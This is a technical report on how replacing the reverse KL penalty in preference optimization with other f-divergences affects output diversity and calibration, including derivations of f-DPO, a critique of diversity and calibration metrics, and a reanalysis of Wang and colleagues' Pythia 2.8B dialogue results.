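# Effects of alternatives to reverse KL on diversity and calibration in preference optimization

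## What changes when reverse KL is replaced by another divergence?

In the preference optimization stage of language model training, developers collect two responses to the same prompt, ask people or another model which is better, and adjust the model to make responses of the preferred kind more likely. Too much adjustment damages the model, so the training objective also includes a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. This penalty usually uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL, to measure the distance between two probability distributions. Since 2023, several research groups have tried other measures, often hoping for more varied outputs. Some have also looked at calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

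### The objective

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses to produce the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The SFT model then writes pairs of responses, and labellers mark the one they prefer. Training continues with two copies of the SFT model. One stays frozen as the reference model, π₀, while the other keeps learning. Researchers call the second copy the policy, π, because they treat it as a probability distribution over responses, where π(y) is the probability that the model writes response y to the given prompt.

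Most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, to turn choices into numbers. In this model, every response has a hidden reward r(y), and a person prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if higher by 3, about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

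Training then looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × D(π, π₀)

where D is the divergence and β, the penalty strength, sets how closely the policy must stay to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only for responses like those it came from, and the penalty also helps to keep outputs diverse and to stop the policy collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. So diversity was part of the penalty's job from the start.

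Write u for the probability ratio π(y)/π₀(y). Reverse KL is the average of log u over responses that the policy itself produces. With that penalty the best possible policy has a simple form: π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log u + β log Z. Since Z is the same for both responses in a pair, it drops out of the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

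−log σ(β log u₊ − β log u₋)

Here u₊ is the ratio for the preferred response and u₋ is the ratio for the rejected one. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

### Swapping the divergence

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended this trick to a wider family, the f-divergences. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence between distributions p and q is the average, under q, of f(p/q). It is zero when the two distributions agree, and each choice of f makes disagreement costly in a different way. For the penalty, p is the policy and q the reference model, so p/q is the ratio u. Their method, f-DPO, has the loss

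−log σ(β f′(u₊) − β f′(u₋))

where f′ is the derivative of f. For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1. The two 1s cancel and the DPO loss comes back.

The first three columns below follow Wang and colleagues. The last two, calculated from f′, give the change in a response's implied reward, in units of β, when training makes it ten times or one-tenth as likely as it was under the reference model.

| Penalty | f(u) | f′(u) | Ten times likelier | Ten times rarer |
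|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (α = 0) | u log u | log u + 1 | +2.30 | −2.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | +0.60 | −1.70 |
| Alpha-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | +1.37 (at α = 0.5) | −4.32 (at α = 0.5) |
| Forward KL (α = 1) | −log u | −1/u | +0.90 | −9.00 |

Reverse KL treats the two directions alike. The other penalties do not. Under forward KL, the implied reward of a preferred response can never rise by more than β above its starting value, however likely the response becomes, so any larger margin has to come from making the rejected response rarer. Jensen–Shannon has a ceiling too, at about 0.69β. (The Jensen–Shannon function in the table comes to twice the textbook divergence, one of several reasons why the same β does not mean the same restraint from row to row.)

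The trick does not work for every f. Wang and colleagues first tried to copy the DPO derivation directly and ended up with the constant Z inside f′, where it cancels only if f′ is a logarithm. They then went back to the constraints on the problem. The probabilities must add up to one, and none may be negative. At the optimum,

r(y) = β f′(u) + λ − a(y)

The term λ, from the first constraint, is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. The term a(y), from the second, varies between responses and would not cancel, but it is zero wherever the policy gives y some probability. The derivation therefore works if the optimal policy gives every response some probability. Wang and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the reference model gives every response some probability, that f′ is invertible, and that f′ is undefined at zero.

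*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) states the last assumption more exactly, in terms of the limit of f′ as u approaches zero. If f′ falls without bound, as it does in every row of the table, each response keeps some probability. If the limit is finite, the optimal policy can give low-reward responses zero probability. This can happen with the chi-squared divergence, f(u) = (u − 1)², because its f′ approaches −2. Adding u log u to this function makes f′ fall without bound, and Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, list the mixture among the divergences that qualify. Total variation fails for a different reason, since its f′ takes only two values and so can't be inverted.

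### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

The usual argument that a different f-divergence should give more varied text starts with the example of fitting a single bell curve to a target distribution with two separate peaks. The curve cannot match both peaks, and how it compromises depends on the direction of the KL divergence.

Reverse KL averages over the fitted curve, so it becomes large when the curve has mass where the target has almost none. Missing one of the target's peaks adds little to it, so the best fit covers only one peak. Forward KL averages over the target, so it becomes large when the curve misses a region where the target has mass. Its best fit covers both peaks and the empty valley between them. This is why reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

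Wang and colleagues apply this picture to preference training. They argue that reverse KL tends to reduce the diversity of what a model writes, and that other divergences might restore some of it, "especially when the model is under-specified". The hypothesis is reasonable, but the picture describes fitting an overly simple model to a fixed target, whereas preference training adds a penalty to a reward.

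GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined both halves of that step. They repeated the two-peak exercise with a bell curve and got the familiar result. But when they used a flexible distribution, which can set the probability of each outcome separately, both directions of KL recovered both peaks. They class large language models with the flexible distributions. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, instead assume that a real model cannot fully express the optimal policy, so the direction of KL still matters.

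The second difference is how probability depends on reward. Under a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy is π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Probability falls more gently as reward drops than it does under the exponential formula for reverse KL. Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0, and let β be 0.1. The optimal policy produces the worse response about once in 22,000 tries under reverse KL and about once in 21 under forward KL. Reverse KL gives the same split if β is raised to about 0.33, so this gain in variety does not require a different divergence.

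The policy can still collapse despite the gentler fall-off. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, under forward KL, the combined probability of all strategies other than the best is at most β(1 − p)/Δ, where p is the best strategy's probability under the reference model and Δ is its lead in reward over the runner-up. In the two-response example this bound is 5%, and it drops to 0.05% when β is 0.001.

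The hypothesis is harder to support for equally good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that, under both forward and reverse KL, two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model at the optimum. Wu and colleagues' general formula extends this result to every divergence in the table, because the optimal policy is always the reference probability times a factor that depends only on the reward. If the reference model writes one correct proof fifteen times as often as another with the same reward, the optimal policy will too, under any of these penalties.

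So the algebra allows a forward KL penalty to keep more of the reference model's range at a given β, but it doesn't show that the extra range is useful. Small experiments give mixed evidence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics with the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, got better results from reverse KL. It suggests that forward KL kept the policy's entropy, its overall uncertainty, "higher than is useful for math reasoning", so the expected effect seems to have appeared and done harm. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with the opposite effect. A model has one peak for old knowledge and one for a new skill, and further training aims to improve the skill. Forward KL takes probability away from the old peak, even though its mass-covering behavior would be expected to protect it, while reverse KL moves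 the new peak and leaves the old one alone. Experiments are needed to tell whether the two-peak picture predicts anything about a divergence penalty in preference training.

### The same names for a different job

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from using the same terms for two different roles of the divergence. In f-DPO, the divergence penalizes the policy's distance from the reference model, so changing it changes which policy is optimal. A second family of methods keeps the standard reverse KL objective, treats its optimal policy as a fixed target, and uses the divergence to measure how far the current policy is from that target.

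Ji and colleagues prove that maximising reward under a reverse KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the optimal policy. DPO has the same optimal policy, but its loss fits the policy to it using forward KL. DPO can therefore correctly be called a reverse KL method because of its penalty, or a forward KL method because of how it fits the policy.

*f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) generalises the divergence used to fit the policy. The DPO loss is −log σ(β log u₊ − β log u₋). f-DPO replaces the logarithms inside the brackets with f′, while f-PO, in its version for plain preference pairs, keeps them and replaces the outer negative logarithm with a function built from f. With unlimited model capacity and perfect optimisation, the full f-PO objective leads to the same policy for every choice of f, so any difference in diversity between its variants must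 come from real training falling short of these conditions. In f-DPO, the choice of f changes the optimal policy itself.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, noting that f-PO preserves DPO's optimal policy but f-DPO does not. They add that f-PO has this guarantee only in the version that takes more compute, which needs a reward model and sampled estimates of the normalising constant. The version for preference pairs takes less compute but loses the guarantee.

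The fixed-target use is slightly older than f-DPO. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) proposed fitting a policy to any computable target with any f-divergence. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) adds a third use, in which the f-divergence compares the distribution of aligned responses with that of unaligned ones. A claim that "forward KL improves diversity" therefore means little unless the reader knows which two distributions are being compared.

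### Which way alpha runs

The alpha-divergences form a continuous path between reverse and forward KL, but papers number the ends differently. Here α = 0 is reverse KL and α = 1 is forward KL, as in Wang and colleagues and the later method *APO* (2025). Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, reverse this scale, so their α = 0.9 is 0.1 here. *AMiD* (2025) uses an older scale from the statistician Amari, which puts the two KLs at −1 and +1.

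Han and colleagues' paper is the easiest to misread because they swap the names of the two KLs, as they note in a footnote. Their formula for the alpha family is the same as the one in the table, but they describe it as approaching "KL" as α nears 0 and "reverse KL" as α nears 1. This report calls those limits reverse KL and forward KL, respectively, measured to the optimal policy. Their numbers can therefore be used as printed.

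## How do these studies measure diversity and calibration?

Researchers use several kinds of scores to measure how varied a model's outputs are. Some count repeated words, some use the model's own probabilities, and others try to compare meanings. These scores can rank the same models differently, so a reported gain in diversity depends partly on which score the study uses. Calibration has a standard measure, but the studies apply it to two quite different tasks.

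### Counting words

Suppose someone asks a model how to get to the airport and samples three responses:

- You should take the train.
- You should take the bus.
- You should take a taxi.

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of responses, divided by the total number of n-word sequences, counting repeats. Higher values mean more variety. For example, if a set of responses contains 15 words, 8 of them different, its distinct-1 is 8/15, or 0.53. If the same set contains 12 two-word sequences, 7 of them different, its distinct-2 is 7/12, or 0.58.

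Self-BLEU measures overlap between responses instead. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score for how many of a sentence's word sequences also occur in one or more reference texts. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, defines self-BLEU as the average BLEU score when each response is scored with all the others as references. The train response shares 4 of its 5 words and 3 of its 4 two-word sequences with the other two responses, so its BLEU score is the geometric mean, √(0.8 × 0.75) = 0.77. The bus response also scores 0.77 and the taxi response 0.55, for an average of 0.70. Published scores usually include longer sequences too. Lower values mean more variety, except in papers such as *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) that report 1 minus self-BLEU.

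Suppose the model had instead written "You should take the train", "Rail is your best option" and "I would go by rail". Both word-based scores would improve, even though all three answers give the same advice.

| Score | Three means of transport | Three ways to suggest the train |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 (higher is more varied) | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Distinct-2 (higher is more varied) | 0.58 | 1.00 |
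| Self-BLEU, one- and two-word sequences (lower is more varied) | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Predictive entropy, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Calculating the measure in the last row requires the model's probabilities as well as its text. Predictive entropy is the average of −log π(y) over the responses the model produces. It is zero if the model always gives the same response and grows as the model spreads its probability over more of them. If a model could write only three responses, with the probabilities in the table, its entropy would be 1.03 regardless of what the responses meant. A real model has too many possible responses to list, so researchers estimate entropy from samples.

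### Comparing meanings

Embedding distance is meant to compare the meanings of responses rather than their wording. An embedding model converts each response into a vector, and texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) averages this distance over all pairs among 16 responses to the same prompt. The result depends on the embedding model, which may assign a large distance to two answers that differ only in tone and a small distance to two that disagree on one important word.

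The same study also uses a language model, gpt-4o-mini, as a judge. The judge rates the diversity of four responses to a prompt from 1 to 5, with separate instructions for content, surface form and perspective. For a fourth score, logical disagreement, the judge rates how much two responses agree, and Slocum and colleagues subtract that rating from 5. A sensible judge would give the three means of transport a higher content rating than the three train recommendations. The judge's ratings can also reflect the wording of the instructions, the order of the material and the quality of the text.

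Pass@k tests whether variety is useful on problems with checkable answers. It is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single try succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose model A solves one of two problems half the time and never solves the other, while model B solves each a fifth of the time. A does better on a single try, averaging 25% against B's 20%. With ten tries per problem, A averages 50% and B 89%.

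Slocum and colleagues, who call this best-of-N accuracy, found a similar reversal on hard problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. Making a DPO model's sampling slightly more random lowered its success rate on one try from 1.43% to 1.24%, but raised its success rate in 128 tries from 48.75% to 54.07%. Pass@k measures skill as well as variety, because a model that gets better at mathematics also scores higher. A second correct proof also does not raise the score.

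### How well the scores match human judgement

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether common diversity scores detect differences in meaning. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt, making the responses as different as possible in content and structure. The same workers then chose one response and rephrased it five times, keeping the meaning. This produced 100 sets of different responses and 100 sets of rephrasings for each of three tasks: ending a story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word opening.

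A good score should separate the two kinds of set. With the best possible cut-off, distinct-n sorted 67% to 77% of the sets correctly, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. Distances from Sentence-BERT, an embedding model, got 79% to 90%, and ratings from other crowd workers got 81% to 95%. Embedding distance is clearly better than distinct-n for this purpose, though not as good as human ratings.

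*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) compared word-based scores with human diversity ratings of dialogue responses, and the scores did even worse. The rank correlation was −0.13 for distinct-2, in the wrong direction, and −0.15 for self-BLEU with sequences of up to two words, in the right direction but weak. The paper attributes this to the scores measuring vocabulary rather than meaning, which is what people judge.

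Language model judges look better when used with some care. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, asked GPT-4o to rate the diversity of sets of sentences that each had to use the same few given words. On 70 pairs of sets, the judge agreed with five trained annotators about which set was more diverse 80.6% of the time on average. But when Zhang and colleagues asked it to pick the more diverse set, it picked the second one in 87% of cases, even after they swapped the sets at random. They therefore had it score each set separately five times and averaged the scores. Slocum and colleagues also instruct their judge to rate one group at a time, which avoids this bias. The 80.6% agreement was measured on well-written single sentences, so it may not hold for long or badly written answers.

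### Length, sample size and temperature

Longer responses have to repeat common words such as "the" and "of", which lowers their Distinct scores. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) isolated this effect by drawing 2,000 artificial texts at each of several lengths from one fixed distribution of words. The scores fell sharply as the texts got longer. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) concludes that diversity scores "are not meaningfully comparable" when lengths differ. Researchers can cut every text to the length of the shortest, but they may then have to recompute all the old scores each time they add a model.

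Preference training often changes response length. In benchmark figures for Mistral-7B that Kim and colleagues reprint, the DPO model's average response is about 60% longer than the SFT model's. A lower distinct-n after training could therefore come partly from longer answers. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues list response lengths with their diversity scores for dialogue.

These scores also depend on the number of samples. Self-BLEU, as usually defined, tends to rise with more responses because each one adds a reference in which a phrase might appear. Some researchers instead compare responses two at a time and average over the pairs. In the airport example, this change alone lowers self-BLEU from 0.70 to 0.62. Distinct-n tends to fall as the pool of text grows. The embedding distance in Slocum and colleagues also depends slightly on sample size, because their formula includes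 each response's distance from itself, which is zero. The score is therefore 15/16 of the average over pairs of different responses when there are 16 responses, and would be 3/4 of it with four.

Temperature, which controls how random sampling is, can affect measured diversity much more than the choice of divergence does. A temperature below 1 makes likely words likelier, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. For the reverse KL model in Wang and colleagues, distinct-2 is 0.06 at a temperature of 0.6, 0.15 at 1.0 and 0.66 at 1.4. Switching from reverse to forward KL at a temperature of 1.0 adds only about 0.06. Self-BLEU changes less, and not always in the expected direction. For the same model, it rises from 0.867 to 0.880 between temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, then falls to 0.798 at 1.4.

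Much of the diversity that a higher temperature adds may be superficial. Tevet and Berant found that distinct-n tracked temperature more closely than human diversity ratings did, and inferred that temperature mainly changes wording. In one example, a model finished a story about a fire next door. At a temperature of 0.25, four of its five endings were "It was a fire." At 1.1, that ending still appeared, along with some that made no sense.

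### The same name on different scales

Wang et al. and Kim et al. both trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue dataset and sampled at a temperature of 1.0, but their scores differ widely. Predictive entropy is about 12 to 13 in Wang et al. and 2.3 to 3.5 in Kim et al. For plain DPO, self-BLEU is 0.88 in Wang et al. and 0.145 in Kim et al., and distinct-1 is 0.021 and 0.336, respectively.

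Two of these gaps probably come from how many responses each measure used. For self-BLEU, Wang and colleagues sampled 25 responses per prompt and cite the original definition, which would use the other 24 as references for each response. Kim and colleagues sampled five and compared them in pairs. For distinct-1, Kim and colleagues used a single response per prompt, while Wang and colleagues seem to have pooled many. Their value of 0.021 is so low that the pool may have covered many prompts. If it held only the 25 responses to one prompt, and responses were of similar length in the two studies, those 25 together would contain only about one and a half times as many different words as a single response in Kim and colleagues' study.

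The gap in entropy is harder to explain. Units can change the number, and the 1.03 in the airport example becomes 1.49 with base-2 logarithms, or 0.21 per word. But changing the logarithm accounts for a factor of only 1.44, and the gap is more than fourfold. Dividing by length would normally shrink the entropy of a dialogue response by far more than fourfold. Kim and colleagues also report using the code that Wang and colleagues released, and the earlier paper gives no formula or unit that would resolve the discrepancy. All three scores can safely be compared only within a paper.

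### Incoherent text

Random strings of words rarely repeat a phrase, so they count as diverse under distinct-n and self-BLEU. Entropy has the same weakness, since it is highest when a model picks every word at random. Zhang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the words of ordinary sentences and by asking models for grammatical nonsense. Word-based scores often rated this text as highly diverse, while scores based on embeddings were more reliable.

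Slocum and colleagues found that embedding distance kept rising with sampling temperature, even when the output became strings of broken words. The judge's rating of logical disagreement also kept rising, but its ratings of content, surface form and perspective fell at the highest temperatures.

There are probably two reasons for this. The judge is told to look for differences in ideas or viewpoints, and four pieces of gibberish have no ideas or viewpoints to compare. Quality may also affect the rating. In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant found that people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written. They then had workers rate the quality of one response first, and told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. The judge prompts in Slocum and colleagues don't include that instruction.

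Penalizing gibberish in a diversity score is reasonable from a user's point of view, but it complicates any graph of diversity against quality because poor text can then lose points on both axes. Embedding distance has the opposite risk, because a model can appear more diverse when it has only become less coherent.

### Within a prompt and across prompts

Alternative divergences are mainly meant to make a model's answers to the same prompt more varied. Slocum and colleagues measure this variety with 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. In one of their examples, a request for a two-sentence story about a doctor, their DPO model often gave the doctor the same name.

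Variety across prompts is separate from variety among answers to the same prompt. A model might give ten different answers to every question but begin each with the same compliment, or it might repeat one fixed answer per question without any patterns shared across questions. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* examines repetition across the texts in a collection, such as summaries of different news articles. One score it recommends is the compression ratio, which measures how much a file-compression program can shrink the whole collection.

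The distinct-1 score in Kim and colleagues measures neither diversity nor calibration, because it counts repeated words within a single response. A model that gave the same answer word for word every time could still score well.

### Expected calibration error

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

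Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them with a confidence of 0.9, and 75% of those are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. It makes the other 40 with a confidence of 0.6, and 60% of those are right, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the predictions, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The ECE can change depending on how the predictions are grouped. If 80% of the 40 less confident predictions had been right, the model would have been overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, and the ECE would be 0.17. With all 100 predictions in a single group, the average confidence would be 0.78 and the accuracy 0.77, so the ECE would be 0.01 because the two errors nearly cancel.

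A low ECE also doesn't mean that the predictions are useful. On a balanced set of two-way choices, a model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero, but its predictions don't help distinguish right choices from wrong ones. So it helps to report accuracy as well, as Slocum and colleagues do, along with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes.

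ECE usually takes the option with the highest probability as the model's prediction, but Wang and colleagues instead sample an option according to the model's probabilities. This makes no difference in a two-way choice, because if the 0.9 on one option is too high by 0.15, the 0.1 on the other is too low by the same amount. With four options, the two versions can give different values.

### Preference labels and factual questions

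Wang and colleagues measured calibration on preference labels. They scored the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt, turned the scores into probabilities, and checked how well these matched the labels. An answer counts as correct if it agrees with the labeller. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37% between raters for this dataset, so a well-calibrated model should be unsure about many of the pairs.

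Slocum and colleagues used factual multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. They told the model to begin its answer with a letter, then took its probabilities for A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one.

Good calibration on preferences doesn't imply good calibration on facts. If 80% of labellers prefer a confident but false answer to a hesitant true one, a model that gives the false answer an 80% chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated on preferences, but it may still be badly calibrated about the fact.

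The multiple-choice test is limited because it measures confidence in a single letter, not in a longer written answer. Slocum and colleagues also note that ordinary temperature scaling after training works well for this kind of overconfidence, so a new divergence has to be compared with DPO both with and without temperature scaling.

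## What did the original f-DPO experiments find about diversity?

The claim that f-DPO can make a model's answers more varied comes mainly from one dialogue experiment by Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2024). In that experiment, Jensen–Shannon gave almost the same results as reverse KL. Forward KL and the alpha-divergences gave more varied answers but made the model much worse at telling which of two answers people had preferred.

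### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH ("helpful and harmless"), a dataset of conversations in which people chose between two replies from an AI assistant. They compared six penalties: reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon, forward KL, and alpha-divergences with α at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

The training settings came from Rafailov and colleagues' DPO code. The worked example in that code uses the same model and dataset, with one pass of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO at a penalty strength (β) of 0.1. Wang and colleagues don't give β for their diversity results, but it was probably also 0.1, since they used that value in a separate experiment on film reviews.

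Each trained model then wrote 25 responses to every prompt in the test set, at temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. The models used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps the smallest group of likely words whose probabilities add up to 95% and draws the next word from that group. These are the results at a temperature of 1.0:

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
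|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.021 | 0.151 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.021 | 0.159 | 0.878 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.026 | 0.199 | 0.849 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.028 | 0.206 | 0.841 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.027 | 0.202 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.029 | 0.210 | 0.834 |

Entropy rises and self-BLEU falls with each row down the table, as expected if reverse KL is mode-seeking and forward KL is mass-covering. Distinct-2 is 39% higher under forward KL than under reverse KL. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers can trade accuracy against diversity through their choice of divergence.

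The trade-off between accuracy and diversity is uneven. About two-thirds of the total change in distinct-2, and slightly more of the change in entropy, comes between Jensen–Shannon and α = 0.3, where accuracy also drops by 7 points. The models fall roughly into two groups, with reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon in one and the four more diverse models in the other. Within the more diverse group, α = 0.5 beats α = 0.3 on all five measures.

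### What the accuracy column measures

Wang and colleagues don't define accuracy, but the term has a usual meaning in DPO software. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library describes it as how often the preferred response gets a higher implied reward than the rejected one. In f-DPO the implied reward is βf′(u), plus a constant that is the same for both responses. Because f′ increases with u for all six penalties, the preferred response gets the higher reward when u₊ is larger than u₋. This means that training multiplied its probability by a larger factor than the rejected response's, even if both probabilities fell.

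Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right, and no model could get close to 100%, because people often disagree about which response in this dataset is better. The reverse KL model scores 17 points above guessing and the forward KL model only 4, a margin about three-quarters smaller.

Wang and colleagues almost certainly measured accuracy on 256 pairs, because all six accuracies are whole multiples of 1/256, which would be very unlikely by chance. Reverse KL's 67.19% is 172/256, Jensen–Shannon's 66.80% is 171/256, and forward KL's 54.30% is 139/256. If they did use 256 pairs, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, while reverse KL leads Jensen–Shannon by one pair and α = 0.5 leads α = 0.3 by five.

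The 33-pair gap between reverse KL and forward KL is too large to be explained by the chance selection of test pairs. But the forward KL model got only 139 of 256 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time, so the model may have learned very little about which responses people prefer.

Accuracy is also a weak measure of how well a model writes. It is based on the probabilities the model assigns to two responses already in the dataset, whereas the diversity scores are based on text the model generated. A model could rank existing responses well and still write badly, or the reverse.

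### Why the models might fall into two groups

Wang and colleagues don't explain the jump between Jensen–Shannon and α = 0.3, but the loss function suggests a possible reason. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has left the preferred response as likely as it was under the reference model while making the rejected response 100 times rarer. The loss turns these ratios into a predicted probability that a labeller would choose the preferred response:

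| Penalty | Predicted probability of the labeller's choice |
|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 60% |
| Reverse KL | 61% |
| α = 0.3 | 73% |
| α = 0.5 | 86% |
| α = 0.7 | 97% |
| Forward KL | over 99.99% |

When the predicted probability is close to 100%, the pair contributes almost nothing more to training. Under forward KL, the model can reach that point with a change that would leave it much more to learn from the pair under reverse KL. A hundredfold change in the probability of a whole response is not large, because it is the product of small changes in the probabilities of many words.

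If this happened, the forward KL model stayed closer to its starting point, which would explain both its more varied text and its low accuracy. It would also explain why Jensen–Shannon behaves so much like reverse KL. But the calculation covers only one simple case, and Wang and colleagues don't report how far each dialogue model moved from its starting point.

### No SFT baseline and no repeated runs

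Wang and colleagues don't give a score for the SFT model from which all six models started, so their table shows which penalty led to more variety but not how much of the original variety each preserved. Reverse KL has a distinct-2 of 0.151 and forward KL has 0.210. If the SFT model had scored 0.22, reverse KL training would have removed 0.069, and switching to forward KL would have prevented most of that loss. If the SFT model had scored 0.40, switching would have prevented less than a quarter of the loss.

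The SFT baseline matters most for forward KL, because a model that had barely changed from the SFT model would have nearly the same diversity and an accuracy not much above 50%. The table can't rule out that forward KL training barely changed the model. It also doesn't include reverse KL models trained with a larger β or for less time, which might have had a similar mix of low accuracy and high diversity.

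Wang and colleagues also report no error bars and don't mention repeating any training run with a different random seed. Sampling noise probably has little effect on the diversity scores, because they use 25 responses to every test prompt. Variation between training runs could matter more, since two runs with the same penalty can produce somewhat different models. With only one run per penalty, we can't tell whether that variation is larger than the gap between, say, α = 0.5 and α = 0.7.

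The lead author's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models with Human Preferences* (Wang, 2025), gives the same numbers as the 2023 preprint at all three temperatures. It doesn't add an SFT row or error bars.

### Results at other temperatures

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4, for which they report the three word-based scores but not entropy:

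| Penalty | Self-BLEU at 0.6 | Self-BLEU at 1.4 | Distinct-1 at 0.6 | Distinct-1 at 1.4 | Distinct-2 at 0.6 | Distinct-2 at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.8667 | 0.7975 | 0.0092 | 0.0973 | 0.0615 | 0.6574 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.8679 | 0.7995 | 0.0099 | 0.1025 | 0.0662 | 0.6439 |
| α = 0.3 | 0.8611 | 0.7759 | 0.0136 | 0.1107 | 0.0899 | 0.6952 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.8579 | 0.7603 | 0.0148 | 0.1101 | 0.0950 | 0.6692 |
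| α = 0.7 | 0.8563 | 0.7537 | 0.0139 | 0.1151 | 0.0905 | 0.6659 |
| Forward KL | 0.8515 | 0.7566 | 0.0142 | 0.1233 | 0.0926 | 0.7082 |

Forward KL and the three alpha-divergences beat reverse KL on every diversity score at every temperature. This is the experiment's most solid result. But forward KL doesn't always produce the most diverse outputs of the four. At temperature 0.6, α = 0.5 has the highest distinct-1 and distinct-2, and at 1.4, α = 0.7 has the lowest self-BLEU.

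Jensen–Shannon does less well. Its self-BLEU is slightly worse than reverse KL's at temperatures 0.6 and 1.4, and its distinct-2 is also worse at 1.4. In the ten comparisons across all three temperatures, including entropy at 1.0, Jensen–Shannon is more varied than reverse KL in six, less varied in three and tied in one. Most of the differences are tiny, so these results don't support a general claim that Jensen–Shannon increases diversity.

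The theory gives little reason to expect an increase in diversity at the same β. For Jensen–Shannon, solving r = βf′(u) + λ gives u = s/(2 − s), where s = exp((r − λ)/β). For reverse KL, u is proportional to exp(r/β). Since s increases with reward, dividing by 2 − s boosts the best responses further. For any two responses with different rewards, the optimal policy therefore favours the better one more strongly under Jensen–Shannon than under reverse KL.

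In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal policy produces the worse response about once in 66,000 tries under Jensen–Shannon and about once in 22,000 under reverse KL. A real model may not reach the optimal policy, but the symmetry of Jensen–Shannon's formula clearly doesn't make it a midpoint between reverse KL and forward KL.

### Temperature compared with divergence

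Developers can also get more varied answers by raising the sampling temperature, which needs no retraining. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.4 increases the reverse KL model's distinct-2 more than eight times as much as switching to forward KL does. For self-BLEU, the improvement from the higher temperature is less than twice the improvement from the switch.

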